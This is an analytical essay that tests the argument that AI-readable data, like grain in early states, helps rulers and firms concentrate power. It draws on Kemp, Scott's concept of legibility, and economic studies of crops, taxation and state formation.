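# Whether machine-readable societies make power easier to concentrate

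## The argument that compares data with grain

A machine-readable society is one in which most people, assets and actions leave records that software can link and interpret without a human reader. Some writers argue that such a society makes power easier to concentrate, and they compare its data with grain. The rulers of the first states lived largely on grain, which their tax collectors could see in the field, carry away and store. These writers argue that artificial intelligence now gives governments and large firms a similar hold over people, property and behaviour.

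The clearest published version comes from Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is a history of how states rise and collapse. He calls a society built out of dominance hierarchies, rankings that the people at the top enforce with violence, a "Goliath". In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, recorded in August 2025, Kemp named three kinds of "Goliath fuel", the conditions that favour such hierarchies. The first is a lootable resource, meaning one that others can easily see, steal and store. The second is a weapon that a small group can keep to itself. The third is "caged land", which people cannot easily leave, so rulers have less need to bargain with them. According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp for the magazine Noema, Kemp thinks a state can grow from any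 one of these, though most drew on all three.

Grain is Kemp's model of a lootable resource. It grows in plain view, ripens within a short and predictable period, and can keep for years. Tubers last about six months at best, and farmers can leave many of them in the ground past the usual harvest. Kemp contrasts Egypt with Papua New Guinea, where farming began at roughly the same time but people grew bananas, yams and taro. No state formed there, even after the sweet potato arrived in the seventeenth century and the population boomed. Kemp argues that the kind of surplus matters, whereas an older explanation held that any farm surplus leads to rulers who manage it. Economists have tested this claim about the kind of surplus statistically.

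His examples of the other two conditions are more varied. Bronze axes and swords gave small groups in the Near East an advantage over neighbours armed with copper, wood or stone. Ocean-going canoes gave a similar advantage to the Chumash of California, who used them for raiding. His examples of caged land are Egypt and Mesopotamia, and the idea is close to what the anthropologist Robert Carneiro called circumscription.

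Kemp then gives each condition a modern counterpart. Data joins fossil fuels as a lootable resource. Autonomous and nuclear weapons replace bronze, because one person or a small group can control them. Mass surveillance replaces rivers and walls. He calls the combination the "Silicon Goliath", a hierarchy that extracts data, uses it to run AI systems that help a small elite understand and control everyone else, and holds the weapons to enforce that elite's rules. Kemp also compares what rulers knew in the past with what they can know now. Narmer, the first king of a united Egypt, would have known very little about his subjects, whereas the head of Google or of a modern state can often find out a person's name, tax bracket, searches and political leanings.

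Kemp considers three futures. He thinks the most likely is global collapse, caused by arms races and similar contests, and the least likely is that citizens will break up concentrated power through more democratic institutions. The Silicon Goliath falls between them in likelihood, and he expects it if humanity escapes catastrophe without dispersing power. People living under it might grow richer, but they would have less freedom and less say.

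The comparison treats data both as something worth taking, as grain was, and as the material of surveillance, which rulers use to find people and their other possessions. A king could feed his soldiers with a barley harvest, and he could use a list of barley fields to decide where to send collectors. Evidence that data is worth taking is not evidence that it is useful for surveillance.

### What the first states were

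Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that enforce rules on a population within a territory. Scholars often add that a state must have a specialised bureaucracy, which distinguishes it from a chiefdom. Kemp finds one theory persuasive, that bureaucracies developed once conquerors had to march more than a day from their capital and needed officials to keep order at home.

The first states appeared in five regions. In Egypt the First Dynasty took power between about 3300 and 3100 BCE, and Uruk, in southern Mesopotamia, became a city-state at around the same time. Kemp places the first Chinese state, under the Xia dynasty in the Yellow River valley, more than a thousand years later. In southern Mexico the Zapotec city of Monte Albán dates from about 500 BCE. Kemp dates the last of the first states, Tiwanaku and Wari in the Andes, to around 700 to 800 CE. He also told The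 Great Simplification that about three thousand years generally separated the intensification of farming from the first states, a gap that suggests rulers needed more than a surplus.

These states had few ways of finding out what their subjects owned. According to Kemp, grain appealed to them partly because it required little paperwork, as a collector who came at harvest could see the crop. Most other wealth was harder for outsiders to assess, and officials took many centuries to develop ways to do it.

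### Scott's concept of legibility

The standard account of that effort comes from James C. Scott, an American political scientist who died in 2024 and whose book on early states, *Against the Grain*, influenced Kemp. Scott used the term "legibility" for what officials wanted, meaning how easily a distant administrator can identify, count and compare people, assets or behaviour. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he explained that he had originally wanted to understand why states always seemed to be at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, hill farmers and runaway slaves. He came to see attempts to settle these people as part of a larger project to arrange a population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and prevent it from rebelling. He described the premodern state as "partially blind" because its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, harvests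 or even identities.

The knowledge existed, but in a form that only neighbours could use. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott gave the example of a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so both know from the name where it goes. An ambulance dispatcher cannot work with these names because several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. On state maps the road is Route 77.

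Permanent surnames solved the same problem for people. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no inherited family name. A man might be known as Luigi, son of Paulo, son of Giovanni, which was enough to identify him in his village. But a clerk who wanted to find the same Luigi on a tax roll, a conscription list and a property deed needed a fixed name that tied him to his kin. In 1427 the Florentine state attempted a census, the *catasto*, to record its inhabitants' names, ages, residences, land and wealth. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so surnames were less common where officials had less reach. Tuscans understood what the census was for, and Scott attributes its failure largely to their foot-dragging.

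Standard measures made quantities comparable. Before them, the size of a bushel varied from place to place, and sometimes with who was dealing with whom, so an official could not simply add returns from two districts. Villagers might describe a field by the number of cows it could feed, which depended on its soil as well as its size. A measurement in hectares leaves out the soil, but it lets someone who has never seen the field compare it with any other in the country.

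Land registers linked each measured field to a person who owed tax on it. A cadastral survey maps each plot and lists its owner, which is simple where one household farms one piece of land. Where villagers held pasture in common, or different families had rights to the same ground in different seasons, surveyors had to force the arrangement into categories that did not fit. Scott stressed that such categories carry the force of law, so a register partly creates the system of ownership that it is supposed to describe. In the United States, officials imposed anglicised surnames on Indigenous peoples while issuing property deeds, as part of an effort to seize most of the tribal lands. Canadian officials also imposed surnames on the Inuit, but in the course of running health and welfare programmes.

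Scott argued more broadly that officials gain this clarity by leaving things out. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first estimated the timber in mixed woodland, then replanted it in straight rows of trees of the same species and age, because these were easier to count and cut. The new forests gave steady yields for nearly a century before the soil deteriorated, and they were more vulnerable to disease and storms. People also adapt to whatever officials measure. After France began to tax doors and windows to approximate house size, peasants built houses with fewer of them, which did lasting harm to their health.

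Ignorance also hurt rulers. Scott explains in Cato Unbound that officials without reliable totals either demanded too much and provoked flight or revolt, or failed to collect what was available. Local elites knew this and kept their districts obscure to defend against demands from above.

Scott wrote mostly about governments, but he thought that large companies also standardise the world, though for them simplification has to be profitable. Others later applied the idea to technology firms. In *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, Rinehart (2024) used it chiefly to show how often platforms misjudge their users. He cited a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about the categories Facebook assigns people for advertisers. Only 13% of users thought their categories described them very accurately and 46% somewhat accurately, while 27% felt misrepresented and 11% had no categories.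 The survey predates the wide use of large language models, so its figures are a poor guide to what software can now infer.

### Three meanings of concentrated power

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people can decide for the rest without their agreement. This can happen between a ruler and the ruled, as when a government that once had to negotiate a tax with its subjects can simply assess and collect it.

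Power can also shift inside the government, between the centre and its own officials. Scott illustrates this with the film *Witness*, in which a detective is looking for an Amish boy. The Amish have no telephones, so there is no directory to consult, and many of them share a surname, so the detective has to rely on the boy's mother. Scott observes that a guide can manipulate an outsider in that position. Kings depended in the same way on local notables who knew who owned what, and a good land register made those notables easier to do without. A notable could lose a good deal of influence even if a farmer's tax stayed exactly the same.

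Finally, power can concentrate in firms at the expense of everyone else, including governments. In the remark about what the head of Google can know, Kemp mentions a company and a state together, but their interests may diverge. A ministry that buys its information about the population from a private supplier may gain power over citizens but lose some to the supplier.

### The argument in six premises

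Kemp does not set his case out formally. Put in order, and with Scott's concept added, the argument runs as follows.

1. The physical properties of grain made it possible for rulers to live by taxation. What mattered was the crop's appropriability, that is, how easily someone can take a good from its producer, by tax or by theft, once they know it exists.
2. Rulers who see more need less consent. A ruler who cannot tell what a household has must bargain with the household or with someone who knows it, and better information removes the reason to bargain.
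3. AI can read far more than a census could. Census-takers put fixed questions to people at long intervals, whereas software can interpret messages, images, payments and movements soon after people produce them.
4. What administrators can read, they can take or punish. For assets this means that knowledge leads to revenue, and for behaviour that it leads to obedience.
5. The gain goes to a few. If citizens could read officials as well as officials read citizens, more information would not by itself favour either side.
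6. Escape becomes harder. Exit means leaving a ruler's reach, either by moving away or by shifting to work and assets that the ruler cannot find, and machine-readable records could close off both routes.

Proponents often add that power of this kind would last longer, because well-informed rulers could detect a conspiracy or failing revenue early enough to act. Kemp's position is more mixed. He attributes some of the fragility of the first states to their rulers' weak means of control, but he also holds that hierarchies become more fragile as they extract more from their people and surroundings.

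The step from the first premise to the rest is an argument by analogy. In such an argument, two things share a property, and because one had a certain effect, the other is expected to have it too. This works only if the shared property produced the effect in the first case. Ripe wheat and straw are both yellow, but that is no reason to expect straw to feed an army as wheat does, because wheat's colour is not what makes it nourishing.

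Several properties of grain might explain why it strengthened early rulers. If its visibility was decisive, anything that makes wealth easier to see could have a similar effect, and AI is an obvious candidate. Its durability may have mattered more, because a full granary let a ruler pay soldiers and officials all year round. In that case the modern parallel needs something that can pay them, and the abundance of data does not show that data can. Or farmers may have been easy to tax because they could not leave their fields, in which case the argument would depend mostly on the sixth premise. The circumstances also have to be similar enough, since a property that strengthened the rulers of Uruk might do less for a government that faces independent courts and competitive elections.

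The conclusion could be true even if the analogy fails. Premises 2 to 6 concern administration in general. Without the analogy they would lose a Bronze Age precedent, but evidence from modern tax offices, police forces and companies could still support them. A failure of the fourth premise would do more damage, because a government that can read everything but cannot collect or punish gains little power from what it knows.

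## Why grain was easier to tax than root crops

The first premise is that the physical properties of grain let rulers live off taxes. Most of the evidence comes from comparing cereals, such as wheat, barley, rice and maize, with root crops, such as cassava, yam and taro. Root crops can also feed large populations, but Scott observed in *Against the Grain* that virtually all early states depended on grain, and he knew of none that depended on cassava, yam or taro.

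### What a collector could see, carry and keep

A tax collector can estimate a cereal harvest by walking past the field. The leaves of cassava and taro show where a farmer has planted, but nobody can tell how much food is underneath without digging.

Cereals ripen all together, so farmers have to reap the whole crop at once and store it to feed themselves until the next harvest. A collector who arrives at the right time can find a year's food in one place. Cassava is a perennial that farmers can harvest in any month. They can dig up a few roots as needed and leave the rest growing, so a raid on the house yields little.

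Cassava rots soon after harvest, so a ruler who seized a district's crop would have to feed it to his soldiers almost at once. Dry grain seized in summer could still feed them the following spring.

Grain also provides more energy per load, because roots and tubers are about 70% water, according to *The Origin of the State* by the economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021). Their paper, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in April 2022, is the main statistical case for the first premise.

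Grain is easy to divide. An official can take one sack in ten, mix barley from twenty villages in a single granary and hand it out as daily rations. Yams differ in size and condition, which makes them harder to share out by a fixed measure.

Armies had the same difficulties as tax collectors. Mayshar and colleagues quote the historian William McNeill on the Dutch wars of 1557 to 1609, when villagers along the Spanish army's route began to grow potatoes. They left the tubers in the ground and dug up only what they were about to eat. The soldiers could presumably see the plants, but they would not dig for food when there was grain in the barns. In present-day Malawi, many women, particularly single women, prefer bitter and toxic varieties of cassava because thieves prefer the sweet kind, even though the bitter varieties need much more work after harvest. Both crops were safer because they took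 more labour to turn into a meal.

### Surplus and appropriability

An older theory holds that states arose because farming gave people more food than they needed to survive, and this surplus could support rulers, soldiers and craftsmen who grew no food themselves. Adam Smith, Friedrich Engels and the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe held versions of it, and Jared Diamond repeated it in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). If the theory is right, states should have formed where land was most productive.

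Mayshar and colleagues argue that appropriability mattered rather than surplus, and they use two thought experiments to separate them. In one, a society grows more cassava than it needs. The extra roots rot before anyone can store them or carry them to a distant capital, so the surplus can't feed a distant elite or support a state.

In the other, farmers grow grain and have nothing to spare. Suppose a hundred farmers harvest a hundred units of grain, exactly what they need, and a ruler's men take ten. Some families go hungry, and the population falls until eighty farmers remain. These eighty harvest ninety units because each has more land. They can then eat eighty and give up ten every year. The farmers now produce a surplus, but only because the ruler began taking their grain.

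The economists also doubt that better farming would have left a surplus for long. When food becomes more plentiful in a poor society, more children survive, and the extra people eat the extra food. Hunter-gatherers improved their techniques over thousands of years, and their numbers grew, but they mostly remained in small and fairly equal groups. The change to farming took several millennia, so populations had time to grow with the food supply then too.

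The grain example shows that a ruler could tax farmers without an existing surplus, but not that early rulers did. Surplus and hierarchy would occur together under either theory, and Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test directly which caused the other. Instead, they test whether hierarchy correlates with crop type or with land productivity.

### How the choice of crop limits a tax

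Farmers who can choose what to plant have some protection against a ruler. In the economists' model, farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can tax or steal, and cereals, which collectors can tax and bandits can loot. They plant cereals only where the extra yield makes up for what they expect to lose.

The option of growing tubers limits how heavily a state can tax cereals. As a simplified example, suppose a farm can produce 100 units of food from untaxed tubers or 130 from cereals. At a tax of 20%, a cereal farmer keeps 104 units, slightly more than tubers would provide. At 25%, the farmer keeps 97.5 and should switch to tubers. The break-even rate is 1 − 100/130, or about 23%. If tubers on the same land yield only 60 units, the break-even rate rises to 1 − 60/130, or about 54%.

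| Yield from tubers | Yield from cereals | Highest tax rate before farmers switch | Most a ruler can take from one farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 23% | 30 |
| 60 | 130 | 54% | 70 |
| 150 | 180 | 17% | 30 |

In the last row, both crops improve by 50 units. The farm is much more productive than in the first row, but the ruler can take no more from it, because the farmer's alternative has improved by the same amount. Higher productivity lets the ruler take more only when it widens the gap between the crops. For example, if both of the original yields doubled, the gap would double from 30 units to 60.

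The full model also includes the cost of keeping bandits away. If that cost is 40 units per farm, a ruler who can collect at most 30 cannot cover it, but one who can collect up to 70 can. Mayshar and colleagues therefore predict states only where cereals are much more productive than tubers.

Farmers in the model are better off with a selfish ruler than with no ruler. If bandits would steal 40% of any grain, the farmer whose land yields 100 units of tubers or 130 of cereals would keep only 78 units of cereals, and therefore grows tubers. A ruler who drives off the bandits and takes 20% leaves the farmer with 104. This assumes that the ruler can commit to a tax rate in advance. If he could raise the rate after the harvest, farmers would have less reason to trust the offer.

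### The statistical tests

Mayshar and colleagues ran tests on four datasets, beginning with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which the anthropologist George Murdock published in 1967. The Atlas describes more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies, most of them as observed in the nineteenth century or the first half of the twentieth. It sorts their political organisation into five levels, from no authority above the local community to large states. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked about 0.7 levels higher than the rest.

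That difference might exist only because rulers made people grow cereals. The economists therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects which crop people grow but that rulers could not have affected. Their instrument was how many more calories per hectare cereals could yield than roots and tubers in each place, which they calculated from estimates by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, given the local climate and assuming rain-fed farming with few inputs. When this advantage was one standard deviation larger, a society was about 20 percentage points more likely to have a cereal as its main crop.

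They then looked only at the part of crop choice that climate could explain. On this estimate, growing cereals raised a society by 1.17 levels, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The effect fell to 0.80 with a long list of controls. Land productivity had no significant effect once they accounted for cereals. Cereal societies also had heavier taxes, by about one point on a scale from zero to two, but tax data existed for only 56 societies.

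Such an instrument works only if climate affects hierarchy solely through the choice of crop. Tropical climates favour tubers, but they also bring more disease, which might itself hold back states. Places where cereals have a large advantage also tend to be fertile in general. The correlation between the two measures is just under 0.8, which makes their effects difficult to tell apart.

These problems affected the results. Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*, reproduced the published figures almost exactly from the same data, then tried other reasonable choices. Capping the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage halved the estimate that also allowed for land productivity, and it was no longer statistically significant. When they added broad climate zones to the full set of controls, hierarchy was associated with land productivity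 but not with cereals. When they compared only societies that grew cereals with those that grew tubers, reliance on farming predicted hierarchy, but the type of crop did not.

The Atlas is therefore weak evidence by itself. But Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the other three sets of tests, which avoid some of the Atlas's problems.

In one set of comparisons, the economists looked at where the wild ancestors and close relatives of modern crops can grow. Politics could not have influenced this measure of available crops either, because rulers did not decide where wild plants grew. The economists compared it with the presence of states in 450 CE, shortly before the fall of the western Roman Empire, across the territories of 151 modern countries. Territories with wild cereals but no wild root crops scored about half a point higher on a zero-to-one index of state presence, which averaged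 0.38. This combination alone accounted for almost a third of the differences in score between territories.

Territories with both wild cereals and wild root crops were no more likely to have states than territories with neither. This is hard to reconcile with the surplus theory, since people with more crops available should have produced more food. It fits the crop-choice model well, because farmers who could grow tubers could avoid taxes by growing them.

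Another test uses the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Before then, the Americas had only one of the study's cereals, maize, but three of the four main root crops (cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes). The Old World had yams and all the other cereals. The exchange therefore changed the relative value of cereals almost everywhere, by different amounts in different places. Mayshar and colleagues followed 151 territories at fifty-year intervals from 1000 to 1950, comparing each with its own past. A rise of one standard deviation in the cereal advantage increased the hierarchy index by 0.19, and changes in land productivity again had no significant effect.

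Europeans were conquering much of the world in the same period and bringing their own forms of government. When the economists left out the years in which a territory was a colony or protectorate, the effect shrank by about a third but remained significant. The timing is still a problem, because most of the change in hierarchy came in the sixteenth century, while the economists themselves say that farmers in Europe and Africa adopted American crops only in the seventeenth. Their results were similar when they left out the years from 1500 to 1750, but this does not explain why the change began so early.

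The oldest evidence comes from archaeology. The economists divided the world's land into squares of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Of the squares where cereals were the only wild crops, 21% contained a city founded before 400 CE, compared with 1.3% of the others. They then used an atlas of radiocarbon-dated sites, 825 from before farming began in their area and 3,309 from after. In squares where cereals were the only wild crops, the arrival of farming raised the chance of finding a site by 14 percentage points more than in squares with no wild crops. There was no such increase where wild root crops grew. The test compares each square with itself, so permanent differences between regions, such as how thoroughly archaeologists have explored them, cannot explain this result. But it counts sites, which are at best an indirect sign of who ruled the people living there.

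### Which property of grain mattered

These tests compare whole crops, and wheat differs from cassava in visibility, ripening, durability, weight and divisibility. A finding that wheat led to states therefore does not show which difference was responsible. Mayshar and colleagues say that their statistical analysis does not identify the mechanism connecting cereals to hierarchy.

They also list mechanisms that have little to do with taxation. A large granary takes fewer resources per sack than many small ones, so a village might have built one together and put someone in charge of it. Archaeologists have found a communal storage pit in the Jordan Valley from about 9000 BCE, long before any state. A shared store could also have fed families in a bad year, with a leader handing out the food. Grain travels well, so it may have encouraged trade, and traders need someone to keep roads safe and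 settle disputes. A full granary is also worth attacking, so its owners have a reason to organise for war.

All of these depend on people being able to store the crop, and most do not require an outsider to see it growing. Evidence from societies that did not farm also suggests that storage mattered. Some Indigenous groups in California began to rely on salmon, which they caught in season and dried for storage. Shannon Tushingham and Robert Bettinger, whose study Mayshar and colleagues cite, argue that people had avoided this for centuries partly because others could rob the stores. When they adopted it, they also settled in permanent villages and developed more complex societies. A collector could not estimate a salmon catch by looking at a field, but outsiders could seize stored fish much as they could seize grain from a granary.

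If grain was easier to tax mainly because it could be stored, it is a weaker precedent for the idea that data makes power easier to concentrate. Visibility could still have helped, since collectors had to find stored grain before they could take it, but we can't tell from these tests how much.

### Grain, taxes and writing on a language tree

Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, studied the order of events by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. The tree accounts for shared ancestry. Cultures with related languages often inherited their customs from a common ancestor, so two neighbouring kingdoms that both grow rice may not be independent cases. A statistical model estimated how often traits such as grain farming, taxation or statehood appeared and disappeared along the tree's branches, and whether one became more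 likely once another was present.

Grain farming most likely came before states, and it predicted the later appearance of taxes. Intensive farming, with irrigation and fertiliser, was as likely to result from states as to cause them. This counts against the version of the surplus theory in which only intensive methods produced enough food to support a state.

In *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, an article for general readers, the two researchers add that societies tended to lose fruit, vegetables, tubers and other crops as states formed. They take this as a sign that the new states favoured crops they could tax. It also means that grain and rulers could have strengthened each other. Mayshar and colleagues describe a case from central Africa, where maize arrived in the seventeenth century. A leader of the Bushong people promoted the new crop and his people became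 a kingdom, while the Lele, who lived across the river in the same environment, avoided cereals and had no comparable ruler. They treat this as evidence that the crop was important, whereas Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had used the same case to argue that political change came before the change in farming.

Opie and Atkinson found that writing was more likely to appear in societies that already raised taxes, and that societies did not lose it once they had become states. This supports Scott's view that officials adopted writing to record what people owed and had paid. A collector can judge a field by eye, but he cannot remember what a thousand households owe from one year to the next, and his superior in the capital has not seen any of them. On this account, grain made taxation possible, and writing then helped rulers run the tax system.

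Opie and Atkinson acknowledge that their causal conclusions depend on the model's assumptions and that several results are less reliable because some of the data cover few cultures. A tree of languages also represents inheritance better than borrowing, but farmers copied crops from their neighbours and conquerors imposed states on people who spoke other languages. A critique, *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses*, argues that the method cannot identify the causes of state formation at all. If so, the estimated order of events might still be right, but it would not show that grain caused what followed.

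### States fed by taro and potatoes

Mayshar and colleagues write that farming societies that relied on root crops never developed beyond chiefdoms. Hawaii is a possible exception. Its people lived mainly on taro, much of it grown in irrigated ponds, and on sweet potatoes. When Europeans arrived in 1778, paramount chiefs ruled whole islands through appointed land managers who collected tribute every year. The archaeologist Patrick Kirch and others consider these polities to have been states.

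Calling the Hawaiian polities very large chiefdoms risks making the theory true by definition. A better defence is that the chiefs collected pigs, dogs, bark cloth and feathers, most of which kept longer than harvested taro or could be moved on foot. Mayshar and colleagues mention a similar case in Ireland, where the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that pigs fed on potatoes helped the landowning hierarchy to survive. Landlords could take a pig more easily than a potato. Hawaiians also had few places to go if they disliked a chief, so the difficulty of leaving may partly explain the power that the theory attributes to crops. The Hawaiian case suggests that rulers can manage without grain if people turn their food into something easier to take.

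Farmers in the high Andes freeze-dried potatoes by leaving them out on freezing nights, pressing out the water and drying them in the sun. The result, *chuño*, is light and keeps for years. Ancient Origins' *500-Year-Old Freeze-Dried Potatoes Unearthed at Inca Coastal Site* reports that some was found at Tambo Viejo, on the Peruvian coast. The coast is too warm for freeze-drying, so somebody must have carried it down from the highlands.

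Mayshar and colleagues accept that freeze-dried potatoes were "somewhat storable" and that the Incas also grew maize. They admit that it is too simple to treat cereals as the only food rulers could appropriate. Their theory still holds up fairly well, because drying gave potatoes several of the properties that had made grain useful to rulers, although it did not make the crop more visible in the field. How easily a ruler can take something depends partly on the technology for processing and storing it.

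The Inca tax system raises a harder problem, because the state drew most of its wealth from people's labour rather than from the harvests on their own land. Households owed a period of work, in which they farmed the state's fields, built its roads or served in its army. Officials counted people using *khipus*, records made of knotted cords. A ruler who taxes this way needs to know how many adults live in a household and whether they have turned up, but not how much the family has grown for itself. The durability of food still mattered, because the state kept large storehouses to feed the workers.

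Other critics think theories of the state give farming too much weight. The Mongolian historian Lhamsuren Munkh-Erdene argues that horses and other means of transport made states possible by making conquest possible. Peter Turchin, who studies history with quantitative methods, endorses this criticism in *Grain States, Horse Empires* (2026). Mayshar and colleagues confine their claim to states based on agriculture and set aside those that relied mainly on taxing trade, such as Venice. With that restriction, grain was one way for a ruler to raise revenue, and the first premise does not require it to have been the only way.

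### The delay between farming and states

According to Opie and Atkinson, farming spread roughly 9,000 years ago, about 4,000 years before the earliest states appeared. Critics of the surplus theory often cite this delay, but it is also a problem for the grain theory, because many early farmers in the Near East and China grew cereals. Grain may have contributed to state formation, but it was not enough to produce a state quickly.

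Mayshar and colleagues reply that hierarchy developed gradually as people came to depend on stored grain. In the Near East, differences in house size and burials suggest that families were already passing on wealth between about 9500 and 8500 BCE, before people had fully domesticated cereals. In China, too, inequality seems to have come long before states. Ancient Herald's *Central Plain China burials show inequality before states* (2026) describes a study by Dongdong Li and colleagues of more than 2,300 graves from 7000 to 1500 BCE. They found that neither farming intensity nor population size could explain the unequal positions, and concluded that early states stabilised an inequality that already existed. This counts against the idea that more food created elites, but it has little bearing on appropriability, which depends on the kind of food rather than the amount.

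In southern Iraq the delay may be partly explained by how late the land became suitable for farming. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, explain that much of the region was marsh until about 3500 BCE. People lived on fish, birds and grazing animals, and had little scope for growing crops. Then the sea level dropped, the climate became drier and the marshes disappeared. By about 3000 BCE people could farm the land, though only near rivers. States spread over the next few centuries, so the delay was short if measured from when people there could depend on crops.

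Other conditions were probably needed too. *The Origins of States*, a commentary on research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, reports their finding that states formed faster in rich environments where people had few good alternatives to staying. Schönholzer and François do not think the type of crop determined the outcome. If they are right, a taxable crop could have been widespread for thousands of years before anyone could build a state on it.

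### Rivers and the demand for government

The discussion so far has described rulers mainly as taking from farmers, but Allen and colleagues tested whether the first governments formed because farmers wanted them. Around 2850 BCE, heavy rain in what are now Turkey and Syria flooded the rivers of southern Iraq. The water broke through the banks in places, and within weeks a river had changed course, leaving some settlements without water while others kept theirs.

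Theories of extraction and of cooperation make opposite predictions about what should have happened next. If extraction was the motive, an elite looking for revenue should have preferred places that still had a river, because land without water produces nothing to tax. According to theories of cooperation, the farmers who had lost their river had a reason to want someone to coordinate them, because they now needed long canals that crossed the land of several communities, each with its own leaders.

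The researchers divided the region into five-kilometre squares and followed them from 3900 to 2700 BCE. On average, a square had a 6% chance of belonging to a state, and this rose by 14 percentage points where the river had moved away. The increase came entirely from new states rather than the expansion of old ones. Canals became 12 points more likely, and the nearest city became 11 points more likely to build a defensive wall. The chance that clay tablets from that city recorded tribute doubled.

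The tablets also give some idea of how these governments worked. Before states existed, lineages (large kinship groups) settled disputes and organised work among their own members. The new rulers did the same between lineages. They had no direct authority over individuals and relied on the head of each lineage to deliver labour and tribute. Allen and colleagues conclude that lineages accepted and paid a ruler because they could not organise the canals without one, and that these findings are inconsistent with Marxist theories based on coercion.

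The study seriously challenges the idea that states began as protection rackets, but it does less to challenge the claim that grain was easy to tax. It compares places within a single region where farmers grew similar crops, so differences between wheat and cassava could not have affected the result. Mayshar and colleagues also allow for people wanting a government, since the farmers in their model benefit from protection against bandits. Even a government that people wanted needed an income, and if it collected tribute in kind, barley would have been more useful to it than taro.

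The archaeological periods in the study last 240 years on average, which is too long to show whether a community asked for a ruler before it dug a canal or acquired a ruler afterwards. The canals may have strengthened the ruler in either case. Mayshar and Moav argued in earlier work with Zvika Neeman that irrigation made it easier for a central state to control farmers and take part of their harvest. Allen and colleagues themselves note that many later states were extractive. They suggest that a government needs some enforcement power to coordinate anything, and that rulers could later use this power to extract or repress.

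## Whether rulers who see more need less consent

Grain gave rulers something to tax, but they still had to work out how much to ask for and whether a household that paid little was poor or cheating. The second premise is that a ruler who can answer these questions has less reason to bargain. A ruler could bargain by offering a farmer a larger share of the crop, or a secure hold on the land, in return for hard work. He could also consult a council of villagers or nobles before setting a tax.

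### Rewards and threats

*Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017) models the bargain between a ruler and a single farmer. Its central idea is the transparency of production, meaning how accurately a ruler can tell whether a farmer delivered little because the harvest was bad or because he shirked or cheated. Two of the three researchers also worked on the grain study.

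In the model, each plot of land has one tenant farmer, and the harvest is either large or small. It is large only if the farmer works hard and natural conditions are good. Good conditions occur with probability *p*. A small harvest may therefore result from laziness or bad luck. The ruler sees the harvest but not the farmer's effort or the conditions on the plot. He gets a signal about the conditions, such as the height of the Nile flood. The signal is correct with probability *q*, which ranges from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always correct).

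The ruler always leaves the farmer enough to live on. He has two ways to encourage hard work: paying a bonus for a large harvest, and threatening to evict any farmer who delivers a small harvest when the signal indicates good conditions. Evictions also hurt the ruler, because he loses output while he finds and trains a new tenant.

He will evict some farmers who worked hard. This happens when conditions were bad, which has probability 1 − *p*, and the signal wrongly indicated they were good, which has probability 1 − *q*. A hard-working farmer's chance of wrongful eviction in any year is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

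Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, so *p* is 0.5. If the signal is right 60% of the time, the chance of wrongful eviction is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or one in five. If it is right 95% of the time, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or one in forty.

A lazy farmer always has a small harvest, and so loses the land whenever the signal reads "good". With these odds, that happens half the time, however accurate the signal is. In this example, a more accurate signal spares more hard-working farmers but doesn't catch more lazy ones. The ruler wastes fewer evictions, and the threat of eviction gives farmers a stronger reason to work. Hard work reduces a farmer's risk of eviction from 50% to 20% with the less accurate signal, and to 2.5% with the more accurate one.

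The economists also give a numerical example in which four years out of five are good and the average harvest is one unit. A hard-working farmer needs 0.6 units a year to live on, and each eviction costs the ruler two units. Their formulas give the following results.

| Accuracy of the signal (*q*) | Ruler's best policy | Yearly chance of wrongful eviction | Farmer's expected income | Ruler's expected income |
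|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Bonus only | None | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | Bonus only | None | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | Smaller bonus and threat | 3% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | Smaller bonus and threat | 1% | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 1.00 | Smaller bonus and threat | None | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The ruler starts to use threats once accuracy passes about 0.84. Below that point, better information changes nothing. When the threats begin, the farmer loses about two-thirds of his income above subsistence, but the ruler gains almost nothing at first because the losses from mistaken evictions offset the extra income he takes. The ruler's income then rises as he makes fewer mistakes.

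In the model of Mayshar and colleagues, a ruler with a poor signal never evicts anyone, so his farmers effectively own their land. They therefore attribute property rights in farming societies to what rulers could not see. The economic historian Douglass North had argued that rulers grant such rights to encourage investment, but the model does not include investment.

The model supports the second premise, because a well-informed ruler can offer farmers less and still get them to work. It also suggests the effect may be sudden. A government could improve its information for years without changing how it treats people, until one more improvement makes threats worthwhile.

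### A ruler who already has soldiers

The model assumes that the ruler already has a monopoly on force. He has no rivals, and farmers cannot resist eviction or organise against him. A ruler who knows which farmer is cheating but has nobody to carry out an eviction still has to negotiate. The model can therefore explain how an established ruler uses information, but not how information would give anyone that position.

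Visible wealth may sometimes help create the monopoly. Mayshar and colleagues cite research by de la Sierra on mining regions in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where rival armed groups were fighting for control. When the price of coltan rose, the fighting stopped in areas rich in it and one group took over. Coltan ore is bulky and hard to hide. A rise in the price of gold, which miners can conceal easily, did not have this effect.

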